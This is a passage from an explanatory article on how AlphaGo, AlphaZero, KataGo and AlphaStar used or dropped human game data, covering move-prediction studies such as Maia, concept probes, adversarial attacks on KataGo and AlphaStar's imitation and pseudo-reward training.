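| Training length | Not stated in the paper's Methods | 40 days, 29 million games |

A footnote in the AlphaZero preprint by Silver and colleagues helps fill in the last row. According to the footnote, Master and AlphaGo Zero each trained 100 times as long as AlphaZero. This apparently refers to the eight hours AlphaZero needed to overtake AlphaGo Lee. That would be about 33 days, so Master and AlphaGo Zero probably trained for similar lengths of time. The size of Master's network remains unknown, and a smaller network could account for much of the gap. The rollouts could also have hurt Master if the network judged positions better than simulated games did. Handcrafted features could have helped or hurt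 it.

Even if human data caused the whole gap, it lowered Master's rating by 327 points, about half the gain from either change in architecture. Master still rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee and beat top professionals 60–0, so starting from human games didn't keep it near human level. The ceiling argument holds for imitation, but there is only weak evidence that it holds for self-play that starts from human games.

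AlphaGo Zero established that human games weren't necessary for superhuman Go. To find out whether they were harmful, DeepMind would have had to train the same network twice in the same way, once from random weights and once from weights learned from human games, and the AlphaGo Zero paper reports no such experiment. Some readers still drew a stronger conclusion at the time. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who wrote that systems based on reinforcement learning can perform "much better than those that rely on human expertise".

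### Why does the loop work in board games?

Silver and colleagues say their method applies most directly to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both can see everything. Go is one such game, and it has other useful properties.

The rules are an exact simulator, so the predicted board is correct even after a long line of play. They are also the only reliable source of information at the start of training, when the network's judgements are meaningless. Even random play eventually produces a definite winner, and the network can learn to judge positions near the end of a game before it can judge earlier ones.

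Go games are short and quick to generate. AlphaGo Zero spent about 0.4 seconds on each self-play move, so a game of 150 moves took about a minute. Played one after another, its 4.9 million games would have taken more than nine years, but the team ran them in parallel in three days. A robot or a laboratory can't repeat its experiments nearly that fast.

Go also suits convolutional networks, which are good at recognising a pattern in any location, because a pattern of stones usually means much the same wherever it appears on the board. StarCraft II lacks most of these advantages, and DeepMind used human games again when it built AlphaStar.

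### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

Like Go, chess and shogi have exact rules and clear results, but they fit the network less well. Pawns move in only one direction, and in chess a queen can cross the whole board in one move and many games between strong players end in draws. Silver and colleagues applied almost the same program to all three games to test whether the self-play loop depended on features specific to Go.

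AlphaZero predicts the expected result instead of the probability of winning, which allows for draws. It doesn't use rotations and reflections of the board, even in Go, where they are valid. It also drops the 400-game test for new networks and continually updates one network. It uses the same settings for every game except for the noise at the root, which is scaled to the usual number of legal moves. The Dirichlet parameter is 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go.

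| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | 28 | 72 | 0 | 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | 90 | 2 | 8 | 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks, 3 days | 60 | – | 40 | 34 hours |

In games played at one second per move during training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours and Elmo after less than two. These times are short because 5,000 TPUs were generating games, and nine hours on 5,000 chips equals about five years on one.

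The chess result tests a different kind of human knowledge from the Go results. Stockfish's programmers gave it handcrafted rules for judging positions, such as the value of each piece and the safety of the king, along with an opening book and many search shortcuts, rather than training it to imitate human games. AlphaZero replaced all of these with a learned network and beat Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. The two programs ran on very different hardware, so the exact margin doesn't mean much. The team didn't try AlphaZero with human chess games. They thought some of Stockfish's techniques might have made AlphaZero stronger, but left them out to study self-play on its own.

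AlphaZero's generality lies in its training method. The team trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

### How much did DeepMind still build in?

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputes the claim that these programs started from a blank slate. (He calls the AlphaGo family "AlphaStar"; DeepMind had not yet announced its StarCraft program of that name.) He divides what a system can have before any experience into algorithms, ways of representing the world, and knowledge. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, but its programmers gave it tree search, convolutional layers, the rules of Go and a procedure for exploiting the board's symmetries. Most of the 17 people who wrote the AlphaGo Zero paper already knew Go well, including Fan Hui.

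Marcus contrasts AlphaGo Zero with an earlier DeepMind system that learned Atari games from the pixels and the score, without rules or search. He suspects that DeepMind tried that system on Go and that it failed, though he offers no evidence. He argues that if the Atari system couldn't have learned Go, then part of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from its extra built-in structure, and its success supports building in the right structure.

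The DeepMind team doesn't really dispute the facts. Both papers list the domain knowledge the programs used, including the rules and the grid shape of the input. But some of the items on Marcus's list turned out to be unnecessary. AlphaZero beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero in Go without using the board's symmetries. MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned its own model of each game and used that instead of the rules to work out what each move in its search would lead to. All of these programs still used tree search.

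The closest answer on tree search comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton. It argues that general methods that improve with more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject, and it names two such general methods, search and learning. On this view, building in tree search is quite different from building in Go proverbs, though Marcus would still count tree search as innate structure. His objection is a fair criticism of the phrase "without human knowledge" in the paper's title, but it doesn't affect the finding that the programs didn't need records of human play.

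### The ceiling argument in 2025

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) extend the argument against human data from board games to AI in general. They accept that imitating people can make a system competent at a very wide range of tasks, but think it's unlikely to produce superhuman ability in many important ones. They argue that high-quality human data is running out in mathematics, coding and science, and that it doesn't contain theorems nobody has discovered. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* presents the essay as a successor to *The Bitter Lesson*.

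Silver and Sutton argue that rewards based on human judgment impose the same ceiling. If a human expert scores an action before its consequences are known, the system can't learn strategies that the expert undervalues. Move 37 illustrates this, although the essay doesn't use it as an example. A program trained to please the commentators would have learned to avoid the move, which it could have learned to play if it had been trained to win.

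The essay acknowledges that agents like AlphaZero "did not leap the gap" from simulations with precisely defined rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. It says human data offered a way round this by covering an enormous variety of tasks. It proposes that agents learn from measurable effects in the world, such as exam results for a tutoring program, with users helping to choose which effects count. The plan aims to recreate the conditions of a board game elsewhere, but we can't judge from AlphaZero's results how well it will work.

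Their main recent example also resembles AlphaGo Master more than AlphaGo Zero, because it started from human data. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning. A formal proving system could check each proof exactly, much as the rules of Go determine who won a game.

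Silver and Sutton have since started companies around the idea. Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, according to the blog post *Learning from experience* (2026), and Sutton co-founded Oak Lab, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Their essay acknowledges that systems that move away from human data and human ways of thinking may be harder for people to interpret.

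## What was lost when human data was dropped?

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero became stronger than any human player without training on human games, but a program trained this way may choose moves that people wouldn't, play in a way that people can't follow, or be unprepared for positions that come up in human games. Researchers have carefully measured agreement with human moves in chess. The evidence on whether people can follow the play combines measurement and expert opinion, and the evidence on unfamiliar positions comes mostly from the developers of one Go program and from researchers who attacked it.

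### How often do self-taught engines choose the human move?

In Go, AlphaGo Zero's networks predicted professional moves three to five percentage points less often than the network trained on human games. Chess allows a finer test, because more than a billion games by players of every level are recorded online.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested how well chess engines predict the moves of players on Lichess, a free chess site. They sorted games into nine groups by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900, and took 10,000 games from each. They skipped the first five moves by each side, which many people play from memory, and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left. This left about 500,000 positions per group. The test compared three families of engine:

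- Stockfish, with its search limited to depths from 1 to 15.
- Leela Chess Zero, an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero, in eight versions saved at different stages of self-play.
- Maia, a set of nine networks based on AlphaZero's design but trained to predict human moves. Each learned from 12 million games between players in one rating group.

Stockfish chose the same move as the human player 33–41% of the time, and the best version of Leela did so 46% of the time. Maia's best result was almost 53%. Even the worst pairing, a Maia trained on games by players rated 1900 and tested on games by players rated 1100, matched Leela's best score.

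Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, repeated the comparison over a wider range of players and added a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. These are the percentages of human moves predicted:

| Players' rating | Stockfish, depth 15 | Leela 3200 | Maia 1100 | Maia 1900 | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1600 | 36.9 | 40.0 | 51.5 | 48.5 | 51.7 |
| 1600–2000 | 39.8 | 44.3 | 49.1 | 52.3 | 54.2 |
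| Over 2000 | 44.6 | 47.8 | 45.9 | 53.2 | 53.9 |

Leela trails Maia-2 by about 12 points when predicting the moves of the weakest players, but by only 6 for the strongest. Tang and colleagues point out that an engine trained to win predicts a human move only when both choose the same good move. Strong players find good moves more often, so they agree with the engine more often. This may also be why AlphaGo Zero did fairly well at predicting the moves of Go professionals.

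The bottom row shows that training on human data doesn't make a network humanlike in general. Maia 1100, which was trained on weak players' games, predicts strong players' moves slightly less often than Leela, which was trained without human data. AlphaGo's supervised policy similarly learned the habits of strong amateurs on KGS, who were weaker than the professionals it later played.

Stopping self-play early doesn't seem to produce a humanlike weak player either. In the 2020 tests, a version of Leela from early in training matched at most 31% of human moves, well below the strongest version. This difference doesn't appear in the 2024 tests, where the versions labelled 1500, 2200 and 3200 all average about 44%, though the labels may not refer to the same networks as before. Neither paper shows a weaker Leela predicting weak players' moves much better than a strong one does.

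A score of 46% is also not as poor as it sounds, since a player who meets the same position twice may choose different moves. Nobody knows the highest possible score, but better networks have raised the best score achieved. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report that Maia-3 scored 57.1% and Maia-2 52.0% on the same 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games. The gap between self-taught engines and the best predictor of human moves has probably widened, but *Chessformer* didn't test Leela on these positions, and we can't calculate the new gap by combining results from different tests.

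### What does move-matching leave out?

*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises move-matching accuracy for ignoring the natural variability of human decisions. Suppose that in some position people play move A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time. An engine that always plays A matches 50% of human moves. An engine that chooses among the three exactly as often as people do matches only

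$$0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$$

or 38%. The second engine is a perfect imitation of the population, but it gets the lower score. Move-matching is still a fair way to compare Leela with Maia, because each has to name a single move. It's a poor way to judge whether an opponent feels human over many games.

People also differ from engines in how long they think and when they resign. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced Allie, a network that models these behaviors as well as move choice. Its developers knew of no earlier engine that did so.

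A program trained on human games may play less like humans when it uses tree search. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gave Maia a search of ten simulations per move, its agreement with human players fell by 5–10 percentage points. A search that penalises departures from a human policy can avoid this. AlphaGo combined a human prior with a far larger search, so its moves in matches may have been much less human than its supervised policy's 55–57% accuracy suggests. Its team didn't publish how often the moves it chose after searching matched human moves. Part of the drop in agreement may therefore have happened before DeepMind stopped using human games.

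Many chess commentators had the opposite impression of AlphaZero and described its style as dynamic and human. This fits the measurements if they were comparing it with Stockfish, an engine whose rules human experts had written. The strongest Leela in the 2020 tests, a self-taught network, chose the same move as Maia 1900, a model of human players, in 63% of positions, but the same move as Stockfish at depth 15 in only 47%.

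### Can people follow how a self-taught program plays?

People can understand a move that few of them would choose. Silver and colleagues looked for familiar ideas in AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, starting with joseki, the standard corner sequences in Go. They list five professional joseki that the program rediscovered during its three-day training run, including "attach and draw back", the small avalanche and the knight's move pincer.

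AlphaGo Zero didn't always keep the sequences it found. After 10 hours of training, its most frequent corner sequence was weak. By 47 hours it was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the corner on the point three lines from each edge. Professionals often play this too, but AlphaGo Zero later preferred a new variation of it. The team reports that the program generally came to favour previously unknown variants of joseki, the standard corner sequences.

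In the team's description of whole games, AlphaGo Zero's progress also resembled a human's in some ways and differed in others. After three hours, it concentrated on capturing stones "much like a human beginner". After 19 hours, its play reflected which groups could survive, and after 70 hours it played balanced games with several fights at once. But it learned ladders late, although they are one of the first things people learn. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group that escapes one step at a time, and the chase zigzags across the board until it reaches the edge or another stone.

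Silver and colleagues call it surprising that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders so late, but they don't explain it. One plausible reason is that a ladder's outcome can depend on a single stone at the far side of the board, after dozens of forced moves. A person can trace the diagonal and see what lies on it, but a network that learns from game results has to discover that such a distant stone matters. AlphaGo Zero did eventually learn ladders, so the difference is in the order in which it and human players learn.

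These are a development team's impressions of its own program, but chess has a more systematic study. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) examined whether the network represents the concepts that human players use. For positions from 100,000 human games, they calculated the value of each concept, such as king safety or whether a player can capture the opposing queen. Most of the broader concepts came from Stockfish's evaluation rules, and the researchers wrote 116 narrower ones themselves.

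For each concept, they then trained a simple linear formula, called a probe, to predict the concept's value from the activity in one layer of AlphaZero's network. If the probe succeeds on new positions, that layer holds information about the concept in an accessible form. They repeated this for every layer and for many stages of training.

Many of the probes worked well. One accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall evaluation, even though the network had never seen Stockfish or a human game. Information about many concepts began to appear in the network after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The team also tried to reproduce AlphaZero's evaluations from the number of each kind of piece, and the weights settled close to the piece values that beginners learn. Material was the first concept to matter in AlphaZero's evaluations, as it is for human learners,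 and king safety and piece mobility came later.

The match is incomplete, because several concepts, mostly about pawns, couldn't be recovered well from any layer, though this may be a limitation of the probes. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it. McGrath and colleagues didn't run the same probes on a network trained on human games, so we can't tell from their results how much intelligibility AlphaZero lost by starting from random weights. But the results do show that a self-taught network's knowledge need not be wholly alien.

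### Did AlphaZero repeat the history of chess?

McGrath and colleagues also compared AlphaZero's openings with records of human chess going back to 1475. They used entropy to measure how varied the first moves were. Entropy is zero bits if White always plays the same move and 4.32 bits if White plays each of the 20 legal first moves equally often.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | 0.33 bits (before 1800) | 1.87 bits (end of the twentieth century) |
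| AlphaZero's policy, three training runs | 4.32 bits (untrained) | 2.76–3.02 bits (after a million steps) |

Early human chess players nearly always opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and later generations tried more alternatives. AlphaZero started with every opening move equally likely and discarded most of them during training. At the end of training, its policy still looks more varied than human play, but some of that variety comes from the noise and random choices in its training games.

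The opening moves AlphaZero learns to prefer can depend heavily on chance. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black has two main replies on the third move, a traditional pawn move (3...a6) and a knight move called the Berlin Defence. Players long considered the Berlin slightly worse, until former world champion Vladimir Kramnik made it popular at the top level. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times with different random seeds. Two runs ended up giving the Berlin about 90% of the probability, and the other two gave 3...a6 almost as much.

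The researchers see no major theoretical difference between the two replies, so nothing in the rules of chess would lead every run to the same one. This limits how closely any self-taught program can agree with people. Some human habits reflect good play, and a strong program will probably rediscover them. Others are conventions that could easily have been different, and a program can learn those only from records of human games.

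Kramnik, a co-author of the study, examined games between early versions of AlphaZero before he saw any of the measurements. He received 100 random games for each pair of versions and easily found recurring themes. He found that the version from 16,000 training steps valued pieces only crudely. The version from 32,000 steps had fixed that weakness, but it evaluated king safety less well than the version from 64,000 steps. The version from 128,000 steps, in turn, predicted which attacks would succeed better than the 64,000-step version did.

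Kramnik's comments match the probes quite well, so an expert can describe a self-taught program's progress in ordinary chess language. He also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before long-term strategy, but a follow-up test only weakly supported this. From 32,000 to 64,000 steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo in tactical openings and 343 in quieter ones. All of these versions come from early in training, so we can't judge from his assessment how well he could explain the finished program.

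### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

A self-taught program practises the positions that its own play leads to. Suppose a human opening contains five moves in a row that the program would each choose only 2% of the time. The whole sequence then comes up in self-play with probability

$$0.02^5 = 3.2 \times 10^{-9}$$

AlphaGo Zero's longest run had 29 million games, so we would expect this sequence to appear 0.09 times. The network may still play the position well, because it can generalise from similar ones. If the human moves are bad, the program can also tolerate some inaccuracy in its replies. The gap in the training data matters when the neglected moves are good, or when someone uses the program to analyse human games.

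KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does, provides some evidence on whether positions from outside self-play help. According to its training history, its main run at the time used no outside data for the first 117 days. The developers call this part "semi-zero" rather than "zero" because the network received some inputs and training targets specific to Go. For the last 40 days, they experimented with limited amounts of outside data.

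KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* describes the resulting networks. Around 5–10% of the training involved positions from human games and other outside sources, including the flying dagger, a notoriously complicated corner sequence. In some cases the program also received a hint about which move to examine. The developers warn that the new networks aren't necessarily stronger, and may even be slightly weaker against earlier KataGo networks. They suggest this is because the new networks had to learn shapes that rarely occur in their own games. The developers hoped the networks would handle unusual positions and other opponents better, but hadn't yet tested this at release.

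KataGo uses human games differently from AlphaGo. It takes starting positions from them and continues by self-play, rather than learning to copy the human moves. It can therefore learn about positions that people reach without also learning their mistakes.

The developers went much further with Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, an eighteenth-century collection, which is famous as one of the hardest Go problems ever composed. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* explains that about 70% of the games in a special training run started from positions in this problem, and the other 30% were ordinary games, which kept KataGo from forgetting normal play. Only one in six of the problem games started from the original position. The rest started partway through earlier human solutions or lines that KataGo had preferred in the first days of training.

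The team wanted KataGo to be able to analyse the human attempts, and doubted at first that a program could learn the problem well on its own. They say modern Go programs are known to be weak at very large fights and unusual shapes. Both are common in this problem but uncommon in ordinary self-play.

Deliberate attacks have exposed more serious gaps. In the cyclic attack, an adversary program gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the ring while KataGo still evaluates it as safe. In December 2022, KataGo's main training run began to include hand-written positions based on this attack. The research page *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a modified cyclic attack could still exploit a network from a year later. A new "gift attack", in which KataGo gives away two stones for no apparent reason, beat the same network in 91% of games, even with 512 visits of search per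 move.

These failures show that self-play can leave large weaknesses in a very strong program, and that adding examples of one weakness doesn't fix all the others. They are weaker evidence that human game records would have helped. The rings in the cyclic attack are also rare in human games, so a network trained on KGS might have missed them. AlphaGo had learned from millions of human positions, and Lee Sedol still found a position that it misjudged. KataGo's approach makes sense for unusual positions that people do reach, but nobody has published a measurement of how much KataGo gained from it.

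### What have people learned from these programs?

A program that always chose the same move as a professional could teach professionals nothing new about which move to play. These programs' lower agreement with professionals may therefore have been partly useful to human players.

Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how good each move was compared with the program's own choice. Professionals' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also chose previously unseen moves more often, and these moves became associated with better decisions.

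The study compares play over time, so other changes in professional Go could have contributed to the improvement. It also used a program to rate the moves, and players who memorise the openings programs play most often will score well. The ratings are still evidence of real improvement, because the program is much stronger than any of the players. But the first superhuman Go program, AlphaGo, had learned from human games, so the study is good evidence that people can learn from superhuman programs, but little evidence on whether they learn more from programs trained without human data.

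*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) tests this more directly, with AlphaZero and chess. The researchers found that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games. They searched the network for concepts that might be new to people, using its training history to select complex positions. They kept a concept only if another AI system could learn it from examples and it seemed missing from human play.

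Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's choices. All four got better at solving positions of the same kind. With only four participants, some of the improvement could have come from practice or chance. Still, the result suggests that people can learn at least some of what AlphaZero discovered, even without an explanation in words.

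The researchers also noticed that AlphaZero and human players have different aims. AlphaZero learned to evaluate a position assuming that both sides will play as well as possible. A grandmaster has to beat a particular person, and may reasonably choose a line that this opponent will find difficult. Some disagreements between people and AlphaZero may therefore reflect different goals rather than a mistake by either.

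### Was humanlikeness ever a goal?

DeepMind trained these board-game programs to win, and never made humanlike play a goal in itself. AlphaGo's team used human moves to guide the program's search. The AlphaGo Zero paper names superhuman performance without human domain knowledge as its main contribution. By the designers' own standards, agreeing with human players less often was not a failure.

The loss of human-like play matters to someone who wants a practice partner or a teacher. Chess sites usually make an engine beatable by limiting how far it searches, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that this doesn't make it play like a weak person. Stockfish limited to a depth of five never matched more than about 35% of human moves, and it predicted stronger players' moves better than weaker players' moves. Maia predicted both good moves and serious mistakes better than Leela did, so it is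 more useful to a teacher who wants to know where a student is likely to go wrong.

Players can now get this ability from a separate network, which KataGo's developers released in July 2024. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes it as trained on a large number of human games to predict the moves of players of all ranks and from different periods. It runs alongside the usual self-taught network, so users can combine that network's strength with a model of human play. According to the notes for KataGo version 1.15.0, there had been little experimentation with it by then. *Matilda* (2026), a chess and Go system, uses it as the starting point for modelling strong human Go players and uses Maia-3 in the same way for chess.

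A participant in the Go forum thread *KataGo v1.15.x* described the release as KataGo "catching up" on what people did before AlphaZero. The participant pointed out that Go programs such as Crazy Stone and Zen already had networks that imitated human players.

The chess results suggest that the same network design can work both for imitating human players and for playing strongly. Monroe and colleagues used the Chessformer design for Maia-3, and it also added more than 100 Elo to Leela. But they trained the two networks separately, Maia-3 on human games and Leela's on games Leela had played against itself.

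## How did AlphaStar tie its learning to human play?

Suppose a StarCraft agent has learned to build ground units and use them well. If it tries flying units instead, it will handle them badly at first and lose more often, so reinforcement learning will teach it to stop building them. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as one of the main challenges of StarCraft, and it's their chief reason for using human data. They started every agent from a supervised policy, penalised it for departing from that policy, and rewarded the main agents for following plans taken from human games. They also repeatedly reset some agents in the league to the supervised policy.

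### Why does exploration fail in StarCraft?

A made-up example shows how an agent gets stuck. Suppose it wins 50% of its games with ground units and only 20% with flying units, but would win 60% with flying units after practice. If it tries flying units in 5% of its games, it wins 48.5% overall. Training makes it use flying units less often because it wins far fewer games with them than its average. Once it builds them in only one game in 1,000, it gets almost no practice with them and will probably never reach 60%.

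Random variation is unlikely to produce a skilled air attack, because the attack takes so many steps. If an agent has to make 1,000 decisions correctly and gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the sequence about once in 23,000 attempts. At 90%, it effectively never does. Real attacks leave more room for error, but Vinyals and colleagues consider sequences of thousands of steps.

In his 2020 master's thesis, David Choi, who worked on AlphaStar at DeepMind, gives the example of using a Banshee, a flying Terran unit, to raid an opponent with poor air defences. The attacker has to scout those defences, put up several buildings in order, produce the Banshee, research how to make it invisible, and then move it in and out at the right times. A player who leaves out any step does worse than one who never tries the raid, so an agent gets no reward for learning half of the plan.

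AlphaZero avoids this problem by searching, which usually finds better moves than its network proposes. In StarCraft, a search would have to predict the actions of an opponent who is mostly out of sight, and errors in those predictions would add up over thousands of steps. AlphaStar therefore does not use search to improve its policy. Human games partly replace it by providing examples of strategies that already work.

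The team also wanted AlphaStar to be ready for human opponents. Agents that train only against one another may settle on strategies that work within their own population and never face some of the attacks that people use.

This argument against naive exploration is convincing, but it doesn't show that human games are the only remedy. OpenAI Five, which beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2, used handcrafted rewards for intermediate progress, some scripted actions and simplified rules. These choices also gave the system human knowledge, but from its designers instead of from recorded games. DeepMind's huge archive of replays let it keep the full game and do less handcrafting.

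### Learning to imitate ladder players

The AlphaStar team trained its supervised policies on 971,000 replays, which are complete records of games. All the players had a matchmaking rating (MMR) above 3,500, which put them in the top 22%. The team trained a separate policy for each of the three races.

The network chooses the parts of each action one after another, taking the earlier choices into account, so the probability of the whole action is the product of the probabilities of its parts. Suppose a player orders a building, and the network gave 0.5 to that type of action, 0.8 to the worker the player chose, and 0.25 to the location. Ignoring timing, the imitation loss is

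$$-\ln(0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.25) = 0.69 + 0.22 + 1.39 = 2.30$$

nats. Most of the loss comes from the location, so that is where the network has most to learn from this action.

The network also receives the strategy statistic *z*, which the team extracted from the same replay, so during imitation its input includes information about what the player does later in the game. At the start of a game, half of the players in similar positions might be preparing an air attack and half a ground attack. Without *z*, the network can at best give each plan's next step a probability of about 0.5, but with it, the network can learn what players do when they have a particular plan.

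The team set *z* to zero 10% of the time during supervised training. In those cases, the network had to predict the player's actions from the game alone, so the same weights learned to play both with and without a plan. AlphaStar had to play without a plan in its rated games, where it had no *z*.

After the main round of imitation, the team fine-tuned the policies on 16,000 winning games by players above 6,200 MMR. This raised their win rate against the game's built-in "elite" bot from 87% to 96% in Protoss-versus-Protoss games. Using only wins also gave the policies some information about what works, although the training was still imitation.

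The team then entered the supervised policies on the online ladder, without *z*, for 30 games per race:

| Race | MMR of the supervised policy |
|---|---|
| Terran | 3,947 |
| Protoss | 3,607 |
| Zerg | 3,544 |
| Average | 3,699 |

This average is above 84% of human players, even though the network had never practised against an opponent. But it's about 2,500 points below the weakest players in the fine-tuning games. One likely reason for the gap is that small errors accumulate. If the network loses a few workers that a strong player would have saved, it soon reaches situations that are rare in strong players' games, where it has less to imitate and may make worse errors.

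The team wanted the supervised policy to be varied as well as strong, because it would later guide exploration. Vinyals and colleagues report that the supervised agents could build every unit in the game and played differently from one game to the next. A policy that won slightly more often but never built flying units would have guided exploration less well.

### What does reinforcement learning optimise?

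Each AlphaStar agent starts reinforcement learning as a copy of the supervised policy. From then on, the training program adjusts the weights to reduce a weighted sum of several losses. In simplified notation,

$$L = L_{\text{win}} + \sum_k w_k L_k + w_{\text{KL}}\,D + w_H L_H$$

- $L_{\text{win}}$ comes from the result of the game, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
- Each $L_k$ comes from one of the pseudo-rewards for matching *z*.
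- $D$ is the KL divergence between the agent's policy and the supervised policy.
- $L_H$ is a loss that falls as the agent's choices become more varied.
- The weights *w* set how much each term counts.

*An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (2021), which presents a smaller reimplementation based on DeepMind's paper and pseudocode, uses the same ingredients.

The win–loss term works much like the training of AlphaGo's reinforced policy, with a value function to predict the result. The team did not discount later wins, so a win after twenty minutes counts as much as a win after five.

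AlphaGo's method could blame good moves for later mistakes, which would be a bigger problem in games with thousands of actions. The AlphaStar team added an upgoing policy update, UPGO, which learns from the parts of a game that went well. It replaces the final result with the return

$$G_t = \begin{cases} r_t + G_{t+1} & \text{if } Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}, z) \ge V(s_{t+1}, z) \\ r_t + V(s_{t+1}, z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

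Here *r* is the reward, *V* is the value function's prediction for a situation, and *Q* is an estimate of how the game will go after the action the agent took. The calculation follows the actual game as long as the agent's actions do at least as well as predicted. At the first action that does worse, it uses the value function's prediction in place of the rest of the game.

Suppose an agent opens with flying units and reaches a position with a value of 0.2, up from 0 before the opening. It then flies its whole fleet into a trap and loses. The final result of −1 would count against the opening, but UPGO stops before the trap and credits the opening with 0.2, so the agent becomes more likely to play it again. This helps an agent keep a good plan that it can't yet carry out well, but only if it has already tried the plan.

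The entropy term, $L_H$, is a standard way to encourage an agent to keep trying things. For a policy π over *N* actions with entropy *H*(π),

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{uniform}) = \ln N - H(\pi)$$

so rewarding entropy is the same as penalising departures from completely random play. This is a poor guide in StarCraft, where almost all of the possible actions are pointless. The penalty toward the supervised policy also keeps the agent's choices varied, but it concentrates the variety on things that human players do.

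### How does an agent follow a human plan?

The pseudo-rewards give an agent a reason to carry out a strategy before the strategy wins games. For the main agents, which the league is designed to strengthen, the procedure is:

1. Pick a human game at random and take its *z*.
2. Give this *z* to the network as an extra input.
3. Let the agent play a game against an opponent from the league.
4. Compare what the agent built with *z*, and reward it for a close match.

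Step 4 uses a different measure for each part of *z*. For the build order, which lists the first 20 units and buildings, the measure is edit distance. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list into the other. Here is a shortened example for a Protoss player, leaving out workers:

| Position | Human game | Agent's game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pylon | Pylon |
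| 2 | Gateway | Gateway |
| 3 | Assimilator | Gateway |
| 4 | Cybernetics Core | Assimilator |
| 5 | Stargate | Cybernetics Core |

The fifth item in the human player's list was a Stargate, a building that produces flying units. The agent followed the same order but added a second Gateway, which produces ground units, so its first five items didn't include the Stargate. Deleting the extra Gateway and inserting a Stargate at the end makes the lists identical, so the edit distance is 2.

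Comparing the lists position by position would give 3 mismatches in this example, and the gap between this count and the edit distance grows with longer lists. In a list of 20, one extra building in third place could put all 18 remaining positions out of step, while the edit distance would still be 2. Edit distance is therefore a much fairer measure for an agent that nearly followed the plan.

The second part of *z* records which units, buildings, effects and upgrades appeared at any time in the game. The measure here is Hamming distance, the number of entries that differ between two lists of the same length. Suppose the agent never builds the Stargate and makes a ground army instead:

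| | Gateway | Stargate | Void Ray (flying) | Zealot (ground) | Weapon upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human game | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent's game | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Three of the five entries differ, so the Hamming distance is 3. This measure ignores order and timing. It can show that an agent never built flying units, even if its first 20 units and buildings matched the human game.

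Each type of pseudo-reward is active with a probability of 25%. If there were two types, switched on independently, 56% of games would have neither, 38% would have one, and 6% would have both. Vinyals and colleagues don't say whether the draws are independent, or whether units and upgrades count as separate types. They also don't explain why they chose 25%, but a low probability makes sense if the agent is ultimately supposed to win. A plan from a human game may be bad against the current opponent. If *z* includes flying units and the opponent has strong air defences, the agent should learn to change its plan, and it can do so without losing any reward when the pseudo-reward is off.

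AlphaStar has a separate value function for each pseudo-reward, which predicts how well the agent will match that part of the plan. The training program can therefore measure how an action affects the match to the plan separately from how it affects the game's result, so an action can get credit for following the build order even in a game the agent was already losing.

The random choice of *z* addresses the problem of flying units. If 5% of human games include an early air attack, about 5% of the sampled plans will too, however badly the agent's recent air attacks have gone. The agent therefore keeps practicing air attacks, and can start winning with them if they turn out to be strong.

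The designers needed knowledge of StarCraft to choose what *z* should contain, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss how general their method is. Conditioning an agent on a summary of human behaviour would carry over to other fields, but someone would have to choose the relevant features again for each one.

The team also used *z* to test the main agents. It trained other agents on 17 strategies, choosing *z* by hand for each, and checked whether the main agents could beat them. One strategy was a cannon rush, in which a Protoss player secretly builds defensive towers next to the opponent's base. Training an agent to play a chosen strategy would be hard if the network had learned to play the same way regardless of *z*.

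### How does the KL penalty work?

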